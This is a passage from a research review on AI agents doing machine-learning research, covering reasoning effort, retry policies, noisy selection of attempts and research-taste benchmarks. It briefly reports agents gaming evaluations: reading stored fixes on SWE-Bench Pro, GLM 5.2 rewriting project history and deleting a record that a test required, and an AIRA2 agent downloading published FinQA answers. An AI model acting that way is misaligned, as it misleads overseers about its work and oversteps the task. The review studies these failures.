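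More reasoning also changed what the agents tried. Across the models, the share of submissions that altered how the model learns, for example by changing its loss function or training data, rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 64% at the highest. Most of the others changed only settings such as training length or learning rate. Submissions that altered the learning procedure scored 0.226 on average, and the rest scored 0.126. Chi and colleagues conclude that more reasoning helps mainly by leading agents to attempt these deeper changes. The evidence is only suggestive, because stronger models also attempted them more often and a language model classified the submissions.

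Part of the gain came from agents finishing the task more often at higher effort. Nineteen results scored zero because the agent left no usable code or its code produced no usable model. Twelve of these came from the two lowest effort settings and two from the two highest.

The Claude results come closer to a comparison at equal cost. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 ran in Claude Code, and their model calls cost nearly the same at every effort setting. The costs below are totals for all ten tasks.

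| Effort | Opus 5 cost | Opus 5 score | Opus 5 without the puzzle task | Sonnet 5 cost | Sonnet 5 score | Sonnet 5 without the puzzle task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $181 | 0.272 | 0.191 | $93 | 0.099 | 0.107 |
| Medium | $166 | 0.288 | 0.209 | $98 | 0.109 | 0.121 |
| High | $181 | 0.278 | 0.197 | $96 | 0.216 | 0.142 |
| Extra high | $185 | 0.190 | 0.195 | $101 | 0.137 | 0.133 |
| Maximum | $195 | 0.225 | 0.231 | $109 | 0.163 | 0.163 |

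Opus 5 scored lower at the two highest effort settings than at the other three, but almost all of the drop came from one task, training a small model to solve board puzzles. The original code uses reinforcement learning, where the model improves by trial and error. At low, medium and high effort, Opus 5 instead trained the small model to imitate optimal moves and got a perfect score. At the two highest settings, its solutions scored far lower. Imitating optimal moves made a bigger difference to the results than the effort setting did on the other nine tasks combined.

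Without the puzzle task, both models did somewhat better at maximum effort than at low effort, while Opus 5 cost 8% more and Sonnet 5 cost 17% more. This is mild evidence that more reasoning improves results at about the same cost. But each score comes from a single run per task, so the gains could be noise. Chi and colleagues also don't report the number of evaluations for Claude Code, so we can't tell whether the extra reasoning replaced experiments or was added to them.

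The choice of model mattered at least as much as spending. Opus 5 had the highest average score, 0.250, and typically cost $181 for a set of ten tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 0.191 and cost $434.

### One careful attempt or two cheaper ones

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a study of software engineering, compares effort with retrying more directly. It tested eight models with the same tasks, prompts and harness. One of its benchmarks was Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

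Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort settings. But when GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks and failed eight that it had solved before. Each model had only one run per task and setting, so some of these reversals must be luck. On another benchmark, checked with four runs per task, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict.

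The researchers then had the agent make its first attempt at the lowest effort and, if a test showed that it had failed, try again at the highest. The table compares this policy with a single attempt at the highest effort on Terminal-Bench. The policy's costs include both attempts.

| Model | Highest effort only | Lowest effort, then highest after a failure | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 88.6% | −17.4% |
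| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.1% | 83.0% | −8.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.0% | 84.3% | −30.5% |

All eight models solved more tasks this way, four at lower cost and four at higher cost. For Sol, the low-effort attempt solved about a third of the tasks that the high-effort attempt failed. These reversals seem to be due to chance, so a second high-effort attempt might have solved as many. The higher success rate therefore probably comes from having two attempts and a test. The savings come from using little reasoning on tasks that don't need more.

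Scores can rise with reasoning effort partly because the agent searches more persistently for an existing answer, as happened on SWE-Bench Pro, which asks agents to fix or extend real software projects. The project's stored history sometimes contained the correct fix, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and in 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

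The effort setting doesn't isolate reasoning within a single step, either. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every setting, raising effort from low to extra-high increased the average number of model calls from 14.7 to 28.4. Agents also checked their work more often at higher effort, whether they solved the task or failed. GLM 5.2 passed one Terminal-Bench task at lower effort. At maximum effort, it did more checking but also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record that the test required.

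Easy tasks can hide any benefit from more reasoning. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels on two large programming tasks, and the scores were identical at every level. The model already had full marks on both tasks at its default setting, so the experiment could not show an improvement in quality. On the task that involved computer-aided design, the highest setting cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest.

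Starting with a low-effort attempt and retrying if it fails depends on a reliable test of whether the attempt worked, which research tasks seldom have. The agents in *AI4AI-Bench* had only an easily computed proxy for the final score to judge whether a result was good enough or needed another attempt.

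## How well agents pick the best of their attempts

A research agent rarely gets a definite pass or fail. It must choose what to submit using a validation score, which measures each attempt with some error. If it chooses badly, a better attempt from the same run doesn't count toward its result. Pass@k doesn't measure how well the agent chooses, because it counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds.

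### The arithmetic of noisy selection

Suppose each validation score is the attempt's true quality plus a random error. The error might come from a small validation set, a lucky split of the data or the random starting weights of a network. Let q be the standard deviation of true quality across attempts and e the standard deviation of the error. If true quality and error are independent and each follows a bell curve, the scores have a standard deviation of √(q² + e²).

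The highest of k draws from a bell curve lies, on average, some number m of standard deviations above the mean. For ten draws m is 1.54, and for 100 it is 2.51. The winner's average lead over a typical attempt therefore looks like

m × √(q² + e²)

Part of that lead is luck. The real share is q² / (q² + e²), so the winner's true lead is

m × q² / √(q² + e²)

If the true quality of ten candidates and the noise in their scores both have a standard deviation of 1, the winner scores 2.2 above average but is really about 1.1 above. With the same noise and no differences in quality, the winner still scores 1.5 above average. A rising best score is therefore weak evidence of progress by itself.

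The table keeps both standard deviations at 1.

| Attempts | How far above average the winner looks | How far above average it is | The attempt that is truly best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

With noise of this kind, the winner still improves as attempts increase, but only 71% as much as it would with a perfect judge. Better measurement can replace some of the attempts. With ten attempts, halving the error raises the winner's true lead from 1.09 to 1.38, about the same as making 24 attempts with the original error.

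These formulas can't explain why a search's winner would get worse over time, but rare, very large errors can. If one attempt in 100 has a bug that gives it a perfect score, an agent that trusts its scores has a 10% chance of submitting such an attempt after ten tries and a 63% chance after 100.

### The gap between validation and test scores in AIRA

Toledo and colleagues found that, over 24 hours, AIDE's medal rate kept rising when calculated from its validation scores, but its actual medal rate on the test data levelled off and even fell slightly.

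They then gave the agents an unfair advantage by replacing the validation score with the test score throughout the search. The medal rate rose by 9.4 points with Monte Carlo search, 12.4 with evolutionary search, 15 with AIRA's greedy agent and 16.6 with AIDE.

Most of this gain came from choosing the final submission better. When the agents searched with validation scores as usual and the researchers used test scores only to choose the final submission, the medal rate still rose by 9 to 13 points. That was the whole gain for Monte Carlo and evolutionary search. It was more than 60% of the gain for the two greedy agents, so misleading validation scores probably also led them to worse attempts during the search. For comparison, AIRA's new operators and search policies together added about eight points.

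The 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on the gain from better selection. The test set is also a finite sample, so the best test score is partly due to luck, and even a perfect judge of true quality would not always pick the attempt that got it.

Toledo and colleagues also counted the best test score among the three attempts with the highest validation scores. This added about ten points, so a good attempt was usually near the top of the agent's own ranking. But as with pass@k, someone would still have to know which of the three to use.

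Toledo and colleagues blamed the late decline in their 90-hour runs on overfitting, meaning that the agents had come to favour solutions that suited the quirks of their validation data. If so, searching for longer would eventually make the results worse.

### AIRA2 and its hidden evaluation

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *AIRA2*. In AIRA, which several of them had worked on, each script computes its own validation score, often on its own split of the data. Two scores may therefore not be comparable, and a bug can inflate either one.

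One example comes from a competition to predict which of two chatbots a person would prefer, or whether the person would call it a tie. An agent's code stored the true outcomes as text but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned an error of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the predictions were. A search that relied on this score would keep the script as its best, because no later attempt could beat it.

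AIRA2 takes scoring away from the agent:

- Before the search, the harness splits the labelled data once and uses the same split for every attempt. The agent gets 80% for training.
- A separate program scores each attempt on another 10%, the search set. The agent sees the score but never the answers.
- When time runs out, the harness chooses the submission by its score on the last 10%, which has played no part in the search.

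AIRA2 also makes many more attempts than AIRA. Eight agents work in parallel, each with its own H200 GPU, and each can run code and fix errors before submitting. As soon as one finishes, the harness gives it an earlier solution to improve or, 15% of the time, two to combine. The harness is more likely to pick solutions with higher scores.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on 30 MLE-bench competitions, 20 of them of medium complexity, with three runs each. The table gives the average percentage of human entries beaten, with medal rates in brackets.

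| Version | Model | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 (72.2%) | 83.1 (76.7%) |
| Full system | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 71.8 (57.8%) | 76.0 (61.1%) |
| One GPU instead of eight | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 56.8 (41.1%) | 63.5 (51.1%) |
| Eight GPUs, every attempt independent | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 64.0 (45.9%) | 65.2 (47.1%) |
| Eight GPUs, agents report their own scores | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 56.8 (46.5%) | 56.3 (47.5%) |

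The standard errors are three to four points for human entries beaten and about five for medals. The strongest competing system, CobraAgent, beat 72.7% of human entries in 24 hours on a single GPU. Much of AIRA2's lead over it comes from hardware, since AIRA2 had beaten 71.7% after three hours, when its eight GPUs had used the same 24 GPU-hours. CobraAgent also won medals more often, at 78.9%. However, AIRA2 had set aside a fifth of its training data.

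The comparison within AIRA2 is more informative. The agent's result was 15.0 points lower at 24 hours and 19.7 points lower at 72 hours with self-reported scores than with the hidden evaluation. (These figures come from the paper's table; its text gives 13.0 and 18.4.) With self-reported scores, the agent on eight GPUs beat no more human entries after 24 hours than it did on one GPU with the hidden evaluation, and it beat fewer after 72 hours.

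Attempts chosen by their search-set score kept improving on the test data as the run went on, whereas they should have got worse if the agents had been overfitting to the search set. Choosing by the untouched 10% instead made very little difference, and the gap to the attempt with the best test score stayed at about four points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy, inconsistent evaluation had caused most of the earlier apparent overfitting.

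This is good evidence against serious overfitting to the search set within 72 hours. It is less clear what the hidden evaluation fixed, because it introduced a common split, hidden answers and an outside scorer together. The decline it was meant to fix was also small in these runs, where self-reporting agents lost only half a point between 24 and 72 hours. The researchers expect that true overfitting could still appear with more computing power.

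In one run, where the task was to predict magnetic interactions between pairs of atoms, the agent made up for a misleading score. It had its network learn a second, related quantity, and the score got worse. A greedy rule would have dropped the idea. At the next step, the agent saw that training had used only 15 minutes of a possible nine hours and that the error was still falling. It concluded that the network was undertrained, and training a larger one for longer earned a bronze medal. Later changes brought it to gold. Reasoning corrected the search here, but we can't tell from one run how often that happens.

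### A smaller effect in coding sessions

Brilliantov and colleagues found much less benefit from hidden validation data. In their 24-hour experiments, the chosen attempt scored 6.8 points below the best one with independent coding sessions, and 1.9 points below with one long session. They then tested three remedies on independent sessions, using GLM 5.2 and 12 hours in total. The figures are percentages of human entries beaten.

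| Remedy | Chosen attempt | Best attempt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Written rules for sound validation | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Validation answers hidden from the agent | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
| All sessions start from one simple baseline and its data split | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

The shared baseline narrowed the gap most, but mainly by making the best attempt worse. No remedy clearly improved the attempt the agent would submit. The intervals are wide, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

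One possible reason for the difference from AIRA2 is that these sessions were independent. A false high score could lead to the wrong final choice, but not to further work on that attempt. In AIRA2, later attempts build on high-scoring ones, so a single false score can misdirect several agents for days. The models and time limits also differed.

Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that comparable scores matter more than the number of submissions, because independent sessions each split the data in their own way. They haven't tested this, but their results with teams of agents are consistent with it. Teams of three copies that could message each other won far fewer medals than a single agent. If each team had submitted its best attempt, the medal rate would have been 53.0%, compared with 60.4% for the single agent, so the teams had produced solutions nearly as good but picked the wrong ones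 to submit.

### How far search can scale with a better score

With reliable scores, AIRA2 improved throughout its 72 hours, but by less and less. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the Gemini 3.0 results, where P is the percentage of human entries beaten, t the hours and N the number of parallel agents:

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log₁₀(2.631t + 1) × log₁₀(4.854N + 1)

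The estimated score for eight agents is 78.0 at 72 hours and 80.1 at 144 hours, so doubling the run time would add about two points. Doubling the number of agents to 16 instead, and keeping the run at 72 hours, would add nearly three.

The researchers designed the formula to approach 100, so the fact that it does isn't evidence that enough search would solve everything. Reliable selection doesn't help if none of the attempts is good. In a competition on detecting toxic comments, the Gemini 3.0 version beat 8.1% of human entries after three hours and 8.4% after 72 hours.

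The version with independent attempts supports the same conclusion. It had eight GPUs and the hidden evaluation, but each attempt started from scratch. Its result rose only from 64.0 to 65.2 between 24 and 72 hours, and it finished close to the one-GPU version, which could build on earlier solutions. Brilliantov and colleagues had found no significant advantage in building on earlier attempts with a single GPU over one day. The advantage may appear only when a search runs long enough that independent attempts stop finding better solutions.

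### Designing agents for a mathematics competition

Gideoni and colleagues found a particularly clear case of lucky winners when they used search to design harnesses. Each candidate harness made a series of calls to the small model GPT-4.1-nano to answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers compared ShinkaEvolve, an earlier agent-design system called ADAS, and independent sampling with 50 working candidates. Each method selected the harness with the highest accuracy on the 2024 questions, and the researchers then tested that harness on the 2025 questions.

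All three winners lost more than 10 points between validation and test. For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple majority-vote harness by hand, which runs the model on the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer. It lost about five points, probably because the 2025 questions were harder, and it beat every harness the searches had selected.

The arithmetic of selection can account for much of the extra loss. The searches typically scored each candidate on about 100 answers, or three passes through the 30 questions. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 60 passes to bring the standard deviation of the measured accuracy down to 0.5 points. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of passes, three passes leave a standard deviation of at least 2.2 points. For 50 candidates m is 2.25, so the best of 50 equally good harnesses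 would look about five points better than it was. Adding the five points that majority vote lost gives roughly the drop they observed. (This is only a rough check, because the noise differs between harnesses.)

The selected harnesses' validation scores fell when the researchers ran them ten times. Independent sampling's apparent lead over ShinkaEvolve also disappeared. In a comparison of single runs, ShinkaEvolve's harness had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling.

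Evaluating every candidate with 60 passes would cost more than 20 times as much as using three, and a single evaluation already costs $1 to $10. Gideoni and colleagues therefore propose an "evaluation cascade", in which every candidate gets a cheap, noisy test and only the most promising get a more careful one. For 50 candidates, giving each three passes and the top ten another ten takes 250 passes, compared with 500 if every candidate gets ten. The researchers likewise estimate that sending the best fifth to the second stage saves about half. However, a good candidate could do badly on the first test by chance and drop out.

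For the final choice, they considered how results varied as well as the average, and picked the harness whose single run was most likely to beat a single run of every other candidate. With both changes to measurement, independent sampling found a harness that beat all the earlier search winners but only roughly matched a majority vote of ten, a simple known method.

### A limit of principle or of measurement budget

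An agent that keeps consulting the same validation set could, in principle, end up fitting its solutions to that set. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give a bound on how bad this can get. In their setup, the agent learns only whether each new model beats the best so far. Its final model can then depend on the validation data only through a string of yes-or-no answers. For the j-th improvement within T attempts, there are at most N = C(T − 1, j − 1) such strings. With high probability, the validation error rate differs from the true one by at most

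√( ln(2N / δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails at that improvement. With 50 attempts and 5,000 examples, the bound at the seventh improvement is 4.7 percentage points. Making 100 times as many attempts would raise it only to about 7.1 points, while ten times as many examples would lower it to 1.5. A modest increase in data can therefore offset a huge increase in search.

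Bertran and colleagues tested agents running Claude Opus on eight datasets and found that yes-or-no feedback worked at least as well as full scores. The agents could still overfit when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. In that test, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. This is a strong reason to hide the answers from agents, as AIRA2 does. *MLS-Bench* (2026) also found little sign of narrow fitting under more ordinary conditions. For most models, the gap between results in the usual settings and in a deliberately different one shrank as they revised their methods.

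Current agents' ability to pick their best attempt, then, seems to be limited mainly by how much measurement they can do. More money can't always buy more measurement. A Kaggle competition has a fixed number of labelled examples, and any that the harness keeps for selection can't be used for training. If the noise comes from training itself, a second measurement means training the model again, which uses GPU time that could have gone to a new attempt.

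More measurement also doesn't help when the score rewards the wrong thing. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on 20 tasks from recent research, and it beat the best recorded result on 11. When they read the code, they found problems with five of these 11. On FinQA, a set of questions about company finances, the agent had downloaded the published answers, matched them to the test questions and scored a perfect 1.0. More precise scoring would still have picked this attempt, and a person had to read the code to reject it.

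## Do stronger models need fewer experiments?

Some forecasters of AI progress expect that once AI systems write all the code, the main limit on progress will be computing power for experiments. They think better judgment about which experiments to run could loosen that limit.

### Taste as a multiplier

The forecasters call this judgment "research taste". *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presents a forecasting model from a group called the AI Futures Project, describes it as skill in setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The model treats research effort as a product:

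research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is roughly the number of experiments a project can run, and taste is how much it gains from each. If throughput is proportional to computing power, a researcher with twice the taste makes the same progress with half the compute. *TastyBench* therefore calls taste a "compute efficiency multiplier". (The AI Futures model assumes that throughput grows more slowly than compute, so in the model doubling taste is worth more than doubling compute.)

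*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* describes the extreme case, in which a researcher with enough taste could work out the next design from the results of earlier experiments and would need no new ones. This seems unlikely in practice, because taste comes largely from seeing how experiments turn out, and experience with old methods becomes less useful as a field moves on.

The weaker claim, that better researchers need fewer experiments, is plausible, but the forecasters had little data on how fast AI systems were improving at this. They say that only some of their model's numbers are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The lack of data matters because research taste has a large effect on the forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which simplifies the AI Futures model, says that superhuman research taste and full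 automation of coding drive the original model.

### The TasteVal experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of research taste directly in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight research tasks from scratch and have not released them, so a model can't have memorised a solution. The tasks include choosing training data, training and fine-tuning language models, predicting human preferences, and making models resist adversarial prompts.

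They did publish one example, which they left out of the test. The researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must select 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the model's average prediction error on clean text, with every language counting equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher must decide how often to repeat the scarce languages, as well as how to filter out spam and menus.

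The model under test designs the experiments but never writes or sees any code. It sends a description of each experiment to a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, which runs it on one H100 GPU and reports the results. In the language example, the first experiment might use an equal share of each language with no filtering, as a baseline. The coding agent has instructions not to fill in missing details or suggest what to try next, and another model checks each description and report for violations.

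In Brilliantov and colleagues' experiments, changing the model made a somewhat bigger difference than changing the harness, but the better models may just have written better code. TasteVal's division of labour removes this problem because every model has the same coder.

A run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Only one experiment can run at a time. Time the model spends reasoning between experiments doesn't count towards the 40 hours.

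Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours. The experts then directed the same coding agent under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The 20 models had six runs per task.

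### The compute multiplier

The main measure compares how much GPU time the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours / model's GPU-hours

Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long the expert and the model took to reach the weaker run's final score. If the model wins, the expert's time is the full 40 hours and the model's time is the time it took to match the expert's final score. With a multiplier of 2.3, the model needed 40 / 2.3, or about 17 hours. If the model loses, its time is 40 hours. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, so the expert needed about 2.8 hours to reach the score o1 had after 40.

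This comparison works badly for models far from the expert's level. Every model that ends below the expert's first result gets the same multiplier, so the researchers compare each model with whichever of GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5 is closest in release date, then convert the result into expert units. The figure for the newest models is therefore an estimate based on an indirect comparison with the experts, through Opus 5.

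The table shows some of the results. The final score is on a scale where 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the expert's result.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 23.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25.3 |
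| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22.4 |
| Best expert per task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 48.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 (0.27–0.95) | 0.75 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 | 44.0 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 84.8 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above the expert's level. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary by orders of magnitude between them. The overall figure is a geometric mean, which a single task can shift noticeably. For example, multipliers of 10, 4, 1 and 0.5 on four tasks would have a mean of 2.1, but without the first task it would be 1.3.

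The intervals also treat the experts' results as fixed, so they leave out the variation that comes from which experts took part. With 24 people and eight tasks, the baseline is on average the best of three attempts, while each model's figure is an average over its six runs. The baseline would be lower if it used a typical expert's result instead of the best one.

Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single figure, because an unusual set of tasks tends to shift all the models' figures together. From GPT-4 to late 2025, the multiplier of the best models doubled every 14.0 months (interval 6.6 to 54). Since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it has doubled every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0). They still found the faster rate when they varied the analysis, for example by comparing every model directly with the experts. When they excluded the two newest models, the change of pace still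 appeared in 82% of resampled datasets.

### Why final scores show no such jump

Final scores have not accelerated in the same way. Relative to the expert's score, they have doubled about every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8) since 2023, with no significant change in pace.

The two trends are compatible because progress within a run slows. In this invented example, each doubling of GPU time adds 0.1 to the score, and the model always scores 0.1 higher than the expert.

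| GPU-hours | Expert's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The model finishes with a score only 10% above the expert's but reaches the expert's final score in half the time, so its compute multiplier is 2. The flatter the expert's curve, the more GPU time a small lead in score represents. Opus 5.5 similarly finishes with a score 14% above the expert's and has a multiplier of 2.3.

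This may also explain part of the acceleration. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the final score roughly tripled and the compute multiplier rose about tenfold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the score rose only 63%, but the multiplier rose eightfold. The newer models reach scores that the expert reached only in the later hours, when the expert was improving slowly, so each gain in score now saves more GPU time than it used to.

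When Jaffe and Sherburn cut all the runs short, the compute multiplier grew more slowly over the months and final scores grew faster. Both changes would occur if scores level off during a run, because a better score saves less time early on. The uncertainty is too large to tell whether this is the cause, and newer models have also become better at using the later hours. After 30 GPU-hours, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Older models such as o1 tended to find one working solution and then only adjust its settings.

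The three-month doubling time is therefore a reasonable estimate of how fast the GPU time needed to match a given result is falling on these tasks, but not of how fast the results themselves are improving. On RE-Bench in 2024, experts overtook the models when given more time. Jaffe and Sherburn saw no clear sign that a budget of more than 40 hours would let experts do the same on these tasks.

### Fewer experiments or larger ones

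Because the compute multiplier counts GPU time, a model could in principle get a high multiplier by running many small experiments, which would look more like efficient search than good judgment.

In the table, however, Opus 5.5 proposed about half as many experiments per run as the best experts did. The rules required every run to use its whole GPU budget, so Opus 5.5's experiments were larger on average. Excluding proposals that the checks rejected, Opus 5.5 used about 1.7 GPU-hours per experiment and the experts used about 0.9.

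Opus 5.5 matched the experts' final score after about 10 experiments, assuming it spread its experiments evenly over the 40 hours. The experts needed more than 40 experiments to reach that score. In the transcripts, however, Fable 5.1 packed several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually tested one change at a time. If Opus 5.5 also combined training runs, the difference in training runs was smaller than the difference in experiments and may not exist. Jaffe and Sherburn don't report the number of training runs for each model, and they give only total experiments, not how many a model had run when it matched the experts.

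The number of experiments a model proposes isn't a very good indicator of its strength. Opus 4.8 proposed half as many as Opus 4.7 and did better, but o1 proposed as few as the strongest models and did terribly.

A side experiment gives better evidence that the number of training runs isn't what matters. Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do the whole job, including the coding, with the same GPU budget. It made roughly three times as many training runs as when it worked through the coding agent. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 before, a difference well within the noise. The comparison isn't perfect, since working alone also let the model see its own code and logs, and it scored its solutions only half as often. Still, if the agent gained mainly from making more attempts, three times as many runs should have raised its multiplier.

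The transcripts also show models saving GPU time in a way that has little to do with taste. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, which left more GPU time for new ideas but risked building on a lucky result. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than that variation. The experts also cancelled 5.4 experiments per run, compared with 0.6 for Fable 5.1, which cancelled them mostly because of bugs and seldom because an idea was failing.

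### Predicting results before running anything

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether models can predict results, using 1,173 experiments from the main runs. Each model read the description of an experiment, along with the earlier experiments in that run and their scores, then predicted the next validation score.

Each forecast error here is a multiple of the typical change between consecutive scores earlier in the same run. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because the same experiment gives different scores when repeated. The best models have closed about half of that gap. The error has fallen fairly steadily since GPT-4 Turbo, by about 0.05 a year, and on that trend models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

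Better predictions could plausibly explain why stronger models need fewer experiments, though the study doesn't show that models with better predictions skip more of them. The study also gives reason to doubt that taste could soon replace experiments altogether, since models still fail to predict half of what is predictable in the results.

### More thinking with the same GPU time

TasteVal also allows a cleaner test of reasoning than *AI4AI-Bench* did, because the GPU budget stays fixed when a model thinks longer. Opus 5's multiplier rose from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. It proposed 19 experiments at low effort, 25 at medium and 22 at maximum, so the gain from medium to maximum didn't come from more experiments.

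Jaffe and Sherburn then built a version that had to keep working during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as Opus 5 at maximum effort, but cost 53% more in total. In the transcripts, this version often wrote down a numerical prediction before an experiment and listed the results that would make it stop early. It also read much more of the literature.

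These habits are close to what people mean by good experimental practice, and the direction of the results is consistent. But the evidence for the extra step is weak. The interval around the 1.38 estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the additional thinking may have had no effect.

### Counting queries on hidden functions

TasteVal's experiments differ in size, which makes them hard to count. Wu, Zhang and Zhang avoided this problem in BBQ-Bench, where a model has to work out a hidden function through black-box queries, choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. Each query is a small experiment, and all of them are the same size. The test has 20 functions, ten on numbers and ten on strings of letters. After each batch of queries, the model writes notes for itself and tries to predict the outputs for a set of test inputs.

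The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 92.5% of the tasks. It needed half as many queries as the next most efficient model to solve 60% of them. It used three queries for the function 3a − 10b + 5c and four for a cubic polynomial, one for each unknown coefficient. Another function returns 1 for numbers above 58 and 0 otherwise. Once Gemini inferred that the output switched only once, it searched for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range. If the threshold could be any of 1,000 numbers, this method finds it in ten queries, while checking one number after another could take hundreds.

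Weaker models often chose queries that couldn't give them new information. In one task, the function moves the alphabetically lowest letter of a string forward one place in the alphabet, the second lowest two places, and so on. GPT-4.1 kept entering strings already in alphabetical order and concluded that the shift depended on a letter's position from the left. Both rules turn "abc" into "bdf", so these queries couldn't expose the mistake. The string "cab" would have, because the true rule gives "fbd" and GPT-4.1's rule gives "dce". GPT-4.1 first tried an unsorted string on its 19th query, and it missed the contradiction.

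More data seemed to hurt GPT-4.1 on this task. It guessed the function correctly in 13 of 200 tries when it saw only a few sample inputs and outputs, but in 4 of 182 rounds when it could also make queries. Clearing its notes between rounds didn't help. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model was finding false patterns in the data it had collected. This result comes from one old model on one task, but it shows why the number of experiments alone is a poor measure of how much a researcher learns.

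BBQ-Bench is good evidence that models can differ greatly in how many queries they need, but weaker evidence that stronger models generally need fewer. The ranking of some models changed as they made more queries, with GPT-4.1 ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash in the first half of the queries and behind it later. Some models also had only two trials per task. A low query count doesn't always mean good queries, because models could also learn from the test inputs. GPT-5.1 worked out that one function looked for the letters "ab" after it saw how many of the test strings contained them.

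Several models beat the human comparison group, which was 12 first-year students at MIT. Wu and colleagues warn that the test may have little to do with real research, which has noisy results and no tidy rule to discover. The models they tested date from 2025.

There is still no comparable count for agents doing realistic machine-learning work. Ferreira and colleagues compared models of different sizes over similar numbers of trials, but they didn't report how many trials each model needed to reach the same score.

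### Taste or skill at improving a score

TasteVal's numbers could be accurate and still not measure taste. Jaffe and Sherburn raise this objection themselves, saying that progress on their tasks seems to come mainly from "shallow and moderate optimization", meaning better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods.

The evidence comes from 540 final solutions, 30 from each of 18 models. Claude Fable 5 searched the literature for each solution and sorted it into one of four classes. A "tuned" solution follows an existing recipe, a "composed" one combines published methods, a "modified" one changes the structure of a borrowed method, and an "invented" one contains something new. None of the 540 solutions counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs, including the experiments that failed.

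The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their solutions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The lack of inventions therefore doesn't distinguish models from people, and it may only mean that 40 GPU-hours on a well-defined task is a poor setting for inventing things. Most solutions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, and most above that level were composed. Composing a solution means choosing which known methods to combine, which is part of research judgment and more demanding than adjusting a learning rate.

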